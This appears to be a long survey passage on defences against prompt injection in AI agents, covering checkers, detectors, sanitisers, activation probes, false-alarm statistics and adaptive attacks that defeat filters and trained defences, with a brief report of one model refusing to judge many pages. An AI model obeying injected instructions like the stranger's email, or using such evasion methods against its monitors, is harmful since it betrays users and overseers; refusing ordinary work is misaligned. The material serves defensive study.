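In one recorded run, a user asked an agent to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. The checker accepted the agent's fetch of Dora's page but flagged its next fetch, which was from a site the user had never mentioned. The two checks took about 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. In the mailbox example, AlignmentCheck would receive the user's request for a summary and the agent's proposed email to an outside address with a document attached. It should return "true", and LlamaFirewall would then halt the run. The document would not be sent, but the user would have to ask for the summary again.

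Chennabasappa and colleagues withhold tool outputs from AlignmentCheck because an injection in them could target the checker as well as the assistant. Some risk remains because the assistant's reasoning may repeat the attacker's words. Task Shield's model does read tool outputs, so an attacker's email reaches it directly.

Withholding tool outputs from the filter can make it harder to tell whether an action serves the user's request. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to complete a to-do list that includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. These instructions come from a tool, but the user wants the assistant to follow them. Task Shield receives both the request and the list, so its model can recognise that paying the bill contributes to the request. AlignmentCheck has to rely on the assistant's account of the list. If an attacker adds an item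 to the list, neither filter has a firm basis for rejecting it, because the user has asked for whatever is on the list. Comparing actions with the user's request rules out fewer of them when the request is broad.

Harm, injection and misalignment with the task are different properties, and each can occur without the others:

| Case | Harmful text | Injected instruction | Action outside the user's task |
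|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant forwards the document because the stranger's email asks for it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant ignores the stranger's email and delivers the summary | No | Yes | No |
| The user asks for a threatening letter, and the assistant writes it | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant misunderstands the user and deletes the day's mail | No | No | Yes |

An alignment check can't replace a harm filter, because it would allow a threatening letter that the user asked for. It can stop an accidental deletion, even though no attacker is involved. Even a perfect injection detector would block a stranger's email containing an injection that the assistant would have ignored.

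### Does the text change a model's behaviour on a test task?

A developer can also give a model a simple task along with the suspicious text and check whether the model still does the task. In known-answer detection, the software generates a random secret key, instructs a detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the suspicious text. If the key is missing from the output, the text has probably diverted the model, so the detector flags it.

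For this job, a model that resists injections is a poor choice, because it would repeat the key even when the text contains an attack. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore fine-tune the detection model to be easier to hijack. It must still repeat the key when the text is clean, and it must fail to do so even when an attacker has worded the injection to avoid detection. They express these aims as a game between the attacker and the developer:

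$$\min_{g}\Big[\,\operatorname{mean}\;\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell(k,\,g(s_d\Vert x_c))-\alpha\,\ell(y_e,\,f(s_t\Vert x_c))\big)\;+\;\beta\,\operatorname{mean}\;\ell(k,\,g(s_d\Vert x_t))\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- g is the detection model, and f is the assistant's model.
- k is the secret key, and s_d is the instruction to repeat it.
- s_t is the user's instruction, and y_e is the output the attacker wants from the assistant.
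- x_t is clean data, and x_c is data with an injection.
- ‖ joins two texts.
- ℓ is the same loss as in StruQ, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole desired output.
- α and β are constants that set the weight of each aim.
- The first mean covers pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and the second covers the clean data.

Suppose the key consists of three tokens. If the detection model gives each a probability of 0.99, the loss is −3 log 0.99, or about 0.03, and the model will repeat the whole key about 97% of the time. If it gives each a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 6.9, and the model will almost certainly fail to repeat the key. The developer wants a loss like 0.03 on clean emails and like 6.9 on the stranger's email.

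The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for data that makes both of its losses small. With such data, the detection model repeats the key, so the injection goes undetected, and the assistant produces what the attacker wants. The outer minimisation represents the developer, who changes the detection model so that it becomes unlikely to repeat the key on this data but remains likely to repeat it on clean data.

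Training alternates between simulating an attack and updating the detection model. In each round, Liu and colleagues use GCG, the gradient search that StruQ's developers used as an attack, to find a string of text that connects the clean data to the injected request. They search for one string that works across many examples, because a separate search for every pair of tasks would take too long. Then they update the detection model on the results. The simulated attacker knows the secret key, which a real attacker would not.

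DataSentinel runs before the assistant and reads only the data. If it checks each email separately, it should repeat the key after reading each of the eleven ordinary ones. After reading the stranger's, it should start responding to the request for the document and omit the key. The polite wording matters less here than it does for Prompt Guard 2, because the test depends on whether a model follows the instruction. But Anna's legitimate request might also divert a model that has learned to be easily diverted. Liu and colleagues evaluated DataSentinel on standard language tasks such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarising, which doesn't show how it would treat an inbox full of requests.

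The method is weaker when the attacker's task matches the user's. For example, if the user asks whether a message is spam, the attacker can add words that make spam look legitimate without giving any instruction, so the detection model has no instruction to follow.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the assistant while it works by running its model a second time at each step. This masked run receives the same tool outputs, but a neutral prompt that normally requires no tools replaces the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool outputs, because the masked run never received the user's request.

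The two runs may not reach the injected task at the same time. A hijacked assistant might finish the summary before sending the document, while the masked run has no summary to write and sends the document immediately. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the real run with all of them. It ignores the text that accompanies the calls, because that can differ even when the calls are identical. A separate model turns each call into a vector, and the software measures the angle between two vectors:

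$$\text{sim}(c,h)=\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|}$$

Here c is a call from the real run, h is a stored call from the masked run, and φ(x) is the vector for a call x. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. MELON reports an attack if the value exceeds a chosen threshold.

In the mailbox example, the masked run receives the twelve emails and may well try to send the document. If the real assistant makes the same call, MELON detects the match. If the real assistant ignores the stranger and writes the summary, there is no match, and the user gets it. Zhu and colleagues considered raising an alarm whenever the masked run made any tool call, but that would have interrupted the user's work even when an attack had failed.

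MELON needs neither training nor access to the model's weights, but it runs the model twice at each step. It compares only tool calls, so it can't detect an injection that just puts a false statement in the summary. If the user tells the assistant to do whatever Anna's email asks, the masked run may follow Anna's request too, which would make a legitimate action look like an attack.

### Removing the passage instead of blocking the document

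If a filter rejects a whole mailbox of twelve emails because of one, the user also loses the other eleven. Sanitising limits this loss by deleting the injected passage and passing on the rest. According to *SpanGuard* (2026), *DataFilter* uses a generative model that receives the user's request together with the untrusted data and removes malicious instructions before the assistant reads the data. *PromptLocate* finds injected instructions within a text. Another method combines a trained detector with a step that divides the text into segments and removes the injected ones.

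Unlike Prompt Guard 2, DataFilter receives the user's request, so it can in principle distinguish an instruction the user wants the assistant to follow from one that a stranger has added. But DataFilter is a generative model that writes out the cleaned text, so it could change a name or an amount by mistake. Software that only deletes marked passages can't introduce such errors.

Sanitising makes a false alarm less harmful but harder to notice. If the filter rejects a user's whole mailbox, the user will know that something went wrong. But if a sanitiser deletes the sentence in which Anna sets a deadline, the deadline will be missing from the summary and the user may not realise it. Even a correct deletion can remove something useful, since the user might want to know that a stranger asked for one of their documents. Task Shield's warnings avoid this loss because they leave the email intact,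 but the assistant still has to resist the instruction.

### A classifier on the assistant's own activations

A developer with access to the assistant's weights doesn't need a separate language model as a filter. A small classifier can read the activations that the assistant computes anyway, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues that measured which role a model assigned to a passage. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained such classifiers to separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. The main version takes the vector h that the model's last layer produces at the final token of the user's message and computes

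$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function from SecAlign's loss, w is a list of learned weights with one for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The result p is the estimated probability that the input is malicious. Training changes only w and b, so the assistant's behaviour stays the same. The classifier adds almost no computation and can stop the assistant after it has processed the input but before it writes anything.

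The vector h can reflect everything the model has processed up to that token. In an agent, this may include the user's request, the emails and the descriptions of the available tools. Fomin points out that text-only detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 have no place in their input for the tool descriptions. In the mailbox example, the developer would read the vector after the last email, when the model has processed both the request for a summary and the stranger's request for a document. The classifier could then use the relation between the two requests, if the activations represent it in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

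The best token position to read from depends on the attack. On a dataset of attacks against an email assistant, a classifier that had not trained on that dataset was right 71% of the time at the last token of the user's message, but only 29% of the time at the last token before the reply. On a dataset of harmful requests, the later position was better, at 65% compared to 43%.

The training labels determine what a trained filter detects. Fomin's malicious examples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract hidden prompts, so a high score can mean that the text is harmful or that it contains an injected instruction. To detect the stranger's email specifically, a developer would need pairs of examples in which the same harmless request comes once from the user and once from the data.

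## How often filters miss attacks and block harmless text

Many filters output a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the software blocks a text. Fomin's classifier, for example, gives the stranger's email a probability of being malicious. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail.

### Choosing a threshold

Fomin found that a classifier caught fewer indirect injections when its threshold was set to flag fewer harmless texts. It caught 64.9% of the injections when set to flag 4.4% of harmless texts, 60.4% at 3.0%, and 20.5% at 0.4%.

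Researchers often summarise a filter's performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. But a deployed filter runs at a single threshold, and a filter with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at the few thresholds where the false alarm rate is tolerable.

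In principle, the right threshold follows from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a text contains an injection, M the cost of missing an attack, and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the text through costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed attack costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should block anything with a probability above 0.01.

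This only works if the filter's score is an accurate probability for the kind of text it is reading, and it rarely is. In Fomin's tests, the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against blocked harmless text was 0.01 on some datasets and 0.73 on another. A threshold tuned on one company's mail may therefore work badly on another's.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a filter screens one million documents, of which 100 contain an injection. It detects 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents.

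| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 injected documents | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless documents | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter raises 10,089 flags, of which 90 (0.9%) are correct. A person spending one minute on each flag would need 168 hours to check them all. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could raise only 90 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. It depends on the share of documents that contain an injection, π, as well as on the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f:

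$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Test sets usually contain about as many attacks as harmless texts, which makes precision much higher in testing than it would be in use. This also inflates F1, the most common summary score for detectors, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. The filter in the example would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that was half attacks, but 0.018 on the million documents.

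Shire and Kim trained a DeBERTa detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, and calculated how the share of its flags that are correct would depend on how common injections are. If one text in ten were an injection, 89% of its flags would be correct, compared with 7% if one in a thousand were.

Data from a deployed browser agent also suggest that false alarms outnumber real attacks in practice. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from web pages that the agent had read over about a year. (This Chen is not the one who led the work on StruQ and SecAlign.) The agent's own injection classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the pages, and the researchers added others that matched suspicious patterns. Three frontier models then voted twice on each page, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of the six votes. Even if the classifier had flagged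 all of these, the vote would have confirmed only about a tenth of its flags. This is a rough measure of precision, because the voters can be wrong too and the classifier's developers may have preferred too many flags to too few.

### Detectors that learn to recognise the dataset

Detection studies usually pool texts from several datasets, train on most of the texts and test on the rest, so the training and test texts come from the same sources. Many of these sources contain only attacks or only harmless text, which lets a classifier label a text correctly by recognising its source. For example, it could label every message from the Enron email archive as harmless without having learned anything about injections.

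Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts and tested a classifier on each dataset after training it on the other 17. The AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 under the usual method, in which training and test texts come from the same datasets. The drop was larger on some datasets, such as the Enron emails, where accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. A classifier that wasn't trained on those emails flagged about one in six of them as attacks, though they were ordinary business messages. A separate classifier, given the same activations as the first, correctly identified which dataset a text came from 89% of the time.

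The results also varied with the model that supplied the activations. On InjecAgent, the benchmark with harmful instructions in a tool's output, a classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's activations detected 98.9% of the attacks, while one using Qwen-3.5-2B's detected none. Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, and none closed the gap.

Two ready-made detectors did badly on the same collection. ProtectAI's detector, which had been too sensitive to the word "ignore" in Li and Liu's example, flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. The detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Neither did much better than guessing, since a program that flagged 82.4% of texts at random would also catch 82.4% of attacks.

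A prompted judge needs no training, but its accuracy depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four different prompts:

| Prompt given to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to classify the text | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
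| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The security analyst judge flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, which would make it unusable as an email filter. It ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and current frontier models are much better judges. But the table is still a reason to distrust any single figure for a prompted judge, whatever the model.

Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and the study favours the activation-based classifier over its competitors. But Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier, did better at the low false positive rates that filters need when attacks are rare. When both classifiers flagged 0.4% of harmless texts, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections, nearly twice as many as the activation-based classifier.

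### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A filter's false positive rate can also be much higher for some users than its average. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and model behaviour. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to be difficult to classify. Their DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts, but 31% of the prompts from public collections and 48% of the prompts they wrote. A simpler word-based detector gave a probability of 0.85 that a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks was an attack.

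The prompts are deliberately hard, so these rates don't predict how often the detector would be wrong on ordinary traffic, but they matter to a security team that wants an assistant to summarise its mail.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The DeBERTa detector gave about a third of these harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, as high as it gives to real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, and the lowest false positive rate they reached on the public prompts averaged 22.6%.

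They also tried adding 419 harmless, security-related examples to the training data. This cut the false positive rate on the prompts they had written from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts only fell from 31.4% to 31.0%. The added examples resembled the written prompts, so the detector had probably learned their style rather than the difference between discussing an attack and making one. Changing the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Li and Liu's repair of PIGuard also used sentences written for the purpose, so it needs testing on harmless text from other sources before anyone relies on it.

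Instruction-like phrasing explains some of the false alarms. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of public prompts that assigned the model a persona, asked it to imagine something or told it to run something, compared with 25% of the other public prompts. Ordinary users often write such prompts.

The format of a text can matter as much as its wording. Shire and Kim wrapped some of their hard harmless prompts in JSON, a format that tools often use to return data, padded others with extra text, or put an official-looking line in front. The DeBERTa detector flagged 81% of these altered prompts, about twice its rate on the full set of hard prompts. It may therefore often flag harmless data that agents read, since much of that data comes in such formats.

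Subject matter also affected error rates. DistilBERT, a smaller detector, caught more than 99% of attacks written in medical, legal or financial terms but only 43.5% of those written in programming terms. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, though that figure varied widely between training runs.

Shire and Kim tested attacks that replaced letters with digits or lookalike characters, or that contained invisible characters. The DeBERTa detector caught 98.7% of them, but it had trained on the same kinds of disguise, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would catch new ones. Prompt Guard 2, which had not trained on this data, caught 32% of the disguised attacks and 37% of the attacks in the main test set. Disguise made little difference to Prompt Guard 2's results because it missed most attacks anyway.

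The second version of the ProtectAI detector caught 86% of attacks in Shire and Kim's main test set but 8% of indirect injections in Fomin's tests. This is probably because most of Shire and Kim's attacks are things a user would type to a chatbot, whereas Fomin's indirect injections are inside emails, code, tables and tool outputs. The 8% figure is therefore more relevant to the mailbox.

### The same web page in different formats

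An agent may read a web page as HTML source code, a plainer text version in Markdown, the outline of buttons and headings that browsers build for screen readers (the accessibility tree), or a screenshot. BrowseSafe++ contains 38,675 attacked pages in all four formats, each paired with an otherwise identical copy without the injection. Most of the injections come from real websites. The pairing deals with part of the problem Fomin identified, because a detector can't tell the two copies apart by topic or source.

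Chen and colleagues tested 16 models with a detection prompt. They also tested BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they had trained on other pairs from the benchmark. The table shows the share of injections caught and, after the slash, the share of clean pages flagged. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive figures and could be off by about a percentage point.

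| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 78% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77% / 17.3% | 61% / 11.4% | 69% / 12.2% |

The frontier models are far better judges than Llama-3.1-8B was in Fomin's tests, but they still trade missed attacks against false alarms. GPT-6 Astra misses few attacks but flags about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flags only about one clean page in 25 but misses a fifth of the attacks or slightly more. At either rate, an agent that reads dozens of pages for one task would usually encounter at least one false alarm.

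Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages. If each refusal counts as a flag, the model's false positive rate on HTML is 23.6%. Among the pages it did judge, the rate is 6.5%.

The format matters more for some models and attacks than for others. DeepSeek V3.1 catches 77% of injections in HTML and 61% in Markdown, even though both contain the full text of the injection. Detection fell by only about 4 points in Markdown for attacks that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. It fell by 14 to 16 points for attacks that tried to change the agent's preferences or role, or tempted it with a supposedly available tool. Models differed more on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 83 to 79.

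A developer could run a filter on several formats of a page and block the page if the filter flags any of them. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from 2025, this raised detection from 73.7% in the best single format to 87.7%. If its misses in the three formats had been independent, the figure would have been about 97%, so the model often misses the same attacks in different formats. The combined filter would also flag at least 35% of clean pages, because GPT-OSS 20B flagged that many in the accessibility tree alone.

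BrowseSafe-Guard has the best figures in the table with only 0.8 billion parameters, but the comparison favours it because it was trained on pages from the same benchmark. Fomin's results suggest that its accuracy would fall on pages from elsewhere. The comparison also favours the frontier models, because a page entered the benchmark only if three frontier models mostly agreed that it contained an injection. The test therefore leaves out attacks too subtle for any of the three to detect.

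Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out a user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked to check it for injections. This supports using a second call as a filter, even a call to the same model, though the models failed to flag about a quarter of the injections they followed.

### Detecting the attacks that work

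A filter's detection rate includes injections that the assistant would have ignored, so a filter could catch 90% of attacks and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods that read a model's internal state. They ran 2,000 injections on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and recorded which ones the model followed. They then measured how well each method separated the successful attacks from 1,000 harmless texts, and how well it separated the unsuccessful attacks from the same texts.

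PIShield, a classifier trained to separate injected inputs from clean ones, detected unsuccessful attacks better than successful ones. On Qwen, its AUC was 0.898 for unsuccessful attacks and 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's instruction, detected successful attacks better. Its AUC on Qwen was 0.691 for unsuccessful attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. Both detectors showed the same pattern on Gemma. A method based on Ye and colleagues' role classifiers also detected successful attacks better on both models.

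To explain this, Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a stronger trace in the activations than a subtle one but affects the answer less, because the model is more likely to recognise and reject it. If they are right, a developer who wants to stop the mailbox assistant from forwarding the document should measure how much the stranger's email influences the response, as well as checking whether the email contains an instruction.

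The evidence is still thin. The researchers, who work at the security company Operant AI, tested two models of similar size with one prompt layout and had to adapt some methods to fit it. They also strengthened some attacks until the attacks succeeded, so successful and unsuccessful attacks may differ in wording as well as effect. But *BASIS*, a concurrent study they cite, had a similar finding. Its detector separated injected from clean inputs perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.707 for predicting which attacks would succeed. A detector trained on attack success reached 0.953.

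### Delay and computing cost

The cost of a filter depends mostly on the size of its model. Chen and colleagues estimate that BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor. The frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages at list prices. Filtering the million documents in the earlier example would therefore cost about $180 with BrowseSafe-Guard and between about $19,000 and $181,000 with a frontier model. Classifiers that read the assistant's own activations should be even cheaper.

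Cheap filters are also faster. A filter that must approve a text before the assistant reads it adds its full running time to the wait, and an agent may need a check at every step. AlignmentCheck's two calls in the feedback example averaged about 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, checking 20 actions one after another would add about 24 seconds to a task. Some users would accept that delay for a bank transfer but not for a summary of the day's mail.

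A filter's false alarms are often a bigger burden than the computing it requires. A frontier model that flags 15% of clean pages would interrupt the agent about 150,000 times over a million pages.

### Checks in ordinary code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. Another model tried to extract them by writing ten attacks per round, for up to 500 rounds, and learning from the replies. The successful defence was a filter made of a few lines of application code, rather than a language model, that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. By the researchers' count, it was tested against 15,000 attacks, and nothing leaked.

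An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model did much worse, and the attacker obtained the secrets after 39 rounds. Defences that relied on instructions in the system prompt lasted 49 to 277 rounds.

The record of zero leaks is limited evidence that the filter works, because the filter and the code that scored the attacks both relied on exact matches. The scoring code searched for the secrets, the assistant's name and long phrases from the system prompt, and the filter blocked almost any reply that this code could have counted as a leak. A reply that encoded the token or spelled it out one letter at a time would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their count of attacks is also inconsistent with their description of six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000. Most of them work for Swept AI, which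 sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

Code like this has an advantage over a model, because no wording can make it ignore a match. But it works only when the developer can list in advance exactly what must not get out, such as a login token, which is a fixed string that has no reason to appear in any reply. The developer can't make such a list for the mailbox, because the document that the stranger wants could be any file, and the user may want to send the same file to someone else tomorrow. A list of forbidden strings also couldn't identify a summary that repeats a stranger's false claim as fact. Those cases require a judgment about meaning and about what the user wants. A language model can make that judgment, but only by relying at least partly on text that the attacker can influence.

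## What an adaptive attacker does to both defences

Most of the success and detection rates so far come from static attacks, which were written before the test and never changed. But the stranger who wants the user's document can send another email if the first fails, and can look up how the assistant's defence works if they know which one it uses.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence or revises it after each failure. Many attacks do both, but a test can include one without the other.

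Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, studied how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. One defence they attacked was a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, such as the unreadable strings produced by the gradient attack GCG. The filter detected 65% of attacks that used ordinary GCG strings, but about 1% when the researchers switched to a search that favours readable text.

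BrowseSafe-Adapt, which Chen and colleagues built on the web pages of BrowseSafe++, starts with the injection found on a page. If that fails, one model reviews the agent's run to work out why, and another rewrites the injection. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much such feedback helps. They gave an attacker model up to 15 attempts in each of 36 contests. It won 13 when it could read its earlier attempts and the replies to them, and none when it couldn't.

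### Four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for finding a working injection into four families. In all four, the attacker proposes candidates, scores the results and builds on the better ones, but the families differ in the access and resources they require.

| Search | What the attacker must have | Budget in published tests |
|---|---|---|
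| Gradient | The model's weights | 256,000 queries to optimise one short string |
| Reinforcement learning | The system's replies and a score for each, sometimes with output probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per case, while the attacker model trains |
| Model-guided search | The system's replies or actions | Up to 800 queries per case |
| People | A working copy of the system to try things on | More than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes |

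The gradient search needs the most access and is the least dependable of the four. Changing a single word can shift a model's behaviour in ways that the gradient doesn't predict. Nasr and colleagues used this search on only one of the twelve defences they tested.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring injections more likely. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues point out in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that this can work when the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded, though the resulting injections tend to resemble each other. In model-guided search, the attacker's weights stay fixed, and it improves because its input includes earlier attempts, their scores and the defended system's reactions. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, extended this search to 16 agents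 that share notes and have 320 queries between them.

People are slow, but they can notice how a particular system behaves and invent an approach for it.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (ASR@100) is about 63%. A developer could therefore truthfully report a 1% attack success rate for an assistant that an attacker who tries 100 times would usually defeat.

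Real attempts aren't independent, for two reasons that push in opposite directions. The first is that some cases are harder than others. If p_i is the chance of success per attempt in case i, and attempts within a case are independent, then

$$\text{ASR@}k = \operatorname{mean}_i\,\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Suppose every case has p_i = 0.01. ASR@1 is then 1% and ASR@100 is 63%. Now suppose instead that attacks always succeed on one case in a hundred and never succeed on the other 99. ASR@1 and ASR@100 are then both 1%, because further attempts never change the outcome. A developer can't tell from ASR@1 alone which situation the assistant is in.

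The second reason is that attackers learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Jain and colleagues' benchmark shows both effects. It has 21 scenarios in which an attacker model tries to make a defender model break a rule of its task, such as by revealing a secret or approving something it should reject. The attacker remembers every round, while the defender starts afresh each time, like an assistant that reads each new email without knowing about the last one. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds:

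| Defender | Lost in round 1 | Lost by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives a slightly higher range for round 15, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Gemini's results happen to look like independent attempts, since 15 attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. But in the 36 contests with and without memory, an attacker that couldn't learn never won, which counts against that explanation. Difficulty also varied widely between scenarios. No attack succeeded in six of them, while Opus lost 9 of its 15 contests in a single scenario about keeping a login secret. These defenders had no tools or filter, so the benchmark measures how well frontier models withstand a persistent attacker, not how well either defence works by itself.

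Newer models are harder to hijack, but attackers still benefit from learning from earlier queries. Kurakin and colleagues tested 100 scenarios in which the injection asks for an unrelated and usually harmless tool call. Their strongest attacker, which used Gemini 4 Argon, hijacked an agent running on the same model in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, it would have succeeded in about 26% within 320 queries.

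Attackers can also reuse strategies that worked in earlier scenarios. Against the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when it began each one without any stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save and reuse those that had worked.

### Eight defences on small models

In March 2025, Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defences one at a time. Three were detectors, four changed the agent's input, and one was adversarial fine-tuning. The agents ran on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, the benchmark that puts harmful instructions in a tool's output. The researchers had white-box access to everything, including the detectors.

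Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence tested. On Vicuna, fine-tuning had cut the success rate of InjecAgent's standard attacks from 56% to 12%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded more than half the time. ProtectAI's detector had caught 61% of the standard attacks. When the injection was optimised against both the agent and the detector, the detector caught 1% of the attacks on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

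Most attackers would have less success against a commercial assistant than in these tests, because the models tested were small and the attacker had all the weights. Zhan and colleagues also report that adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than standard attacks did against undefended ones. The two figures come from different attacks, so they don't show that the defences made the agents weaker.

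### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve defences without most of those limits. They used larger models and attacks that mostly don't require access to the model's weights. They argue that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks gives a false sense of security. Most evaluations still used such lists in 2026, according to Deep and colleagues.

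Three of the defences were prompts. Three were trained models: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Four were filters: ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, check how suspicious text changes a model's behaviour.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks varied. They tested jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They tested StruQ on its own benchmark, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase, and DataSentinel on a set of ordinary language tasks. For most of the rest, they used 80 AgentDojo cases involving office, team-chat and travel tools. Success rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the defences.

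The attacker received a lot of feedback. In the model-guided search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the injections after reading earlier attempts and the defended agent's outputs. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. When a detector guarded the agent, the attacker also saw the detector's verdict and confidence score. Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attack used the probability that the model gave to the chosen phrase.

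The trained models did badly against adaptive attacks. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, usually with text that imitated a more privileged part of the input. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks found by adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Both defences had trained the model on injections that followed a few fixed patterns. Later developers have trained models against attacks that a search generates during training.

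The next table shows how the filters performed when protecting two models. Static ASR is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack. The query count is the median number of queries needed for the first success, excluding cases where the search failed.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: benign utility | Searched ASR | Meta-SecAlign 70B: benign utility | Static ASR | Searched ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
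| None | 74% | 100% | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 90% | 34% | 6% | 94% | 61 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 94% | 68% | 4% | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 58% | 4% | 82% | 70 |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 60% | 0% | 84% | 77 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 38% | 0% | 64% | 93 |

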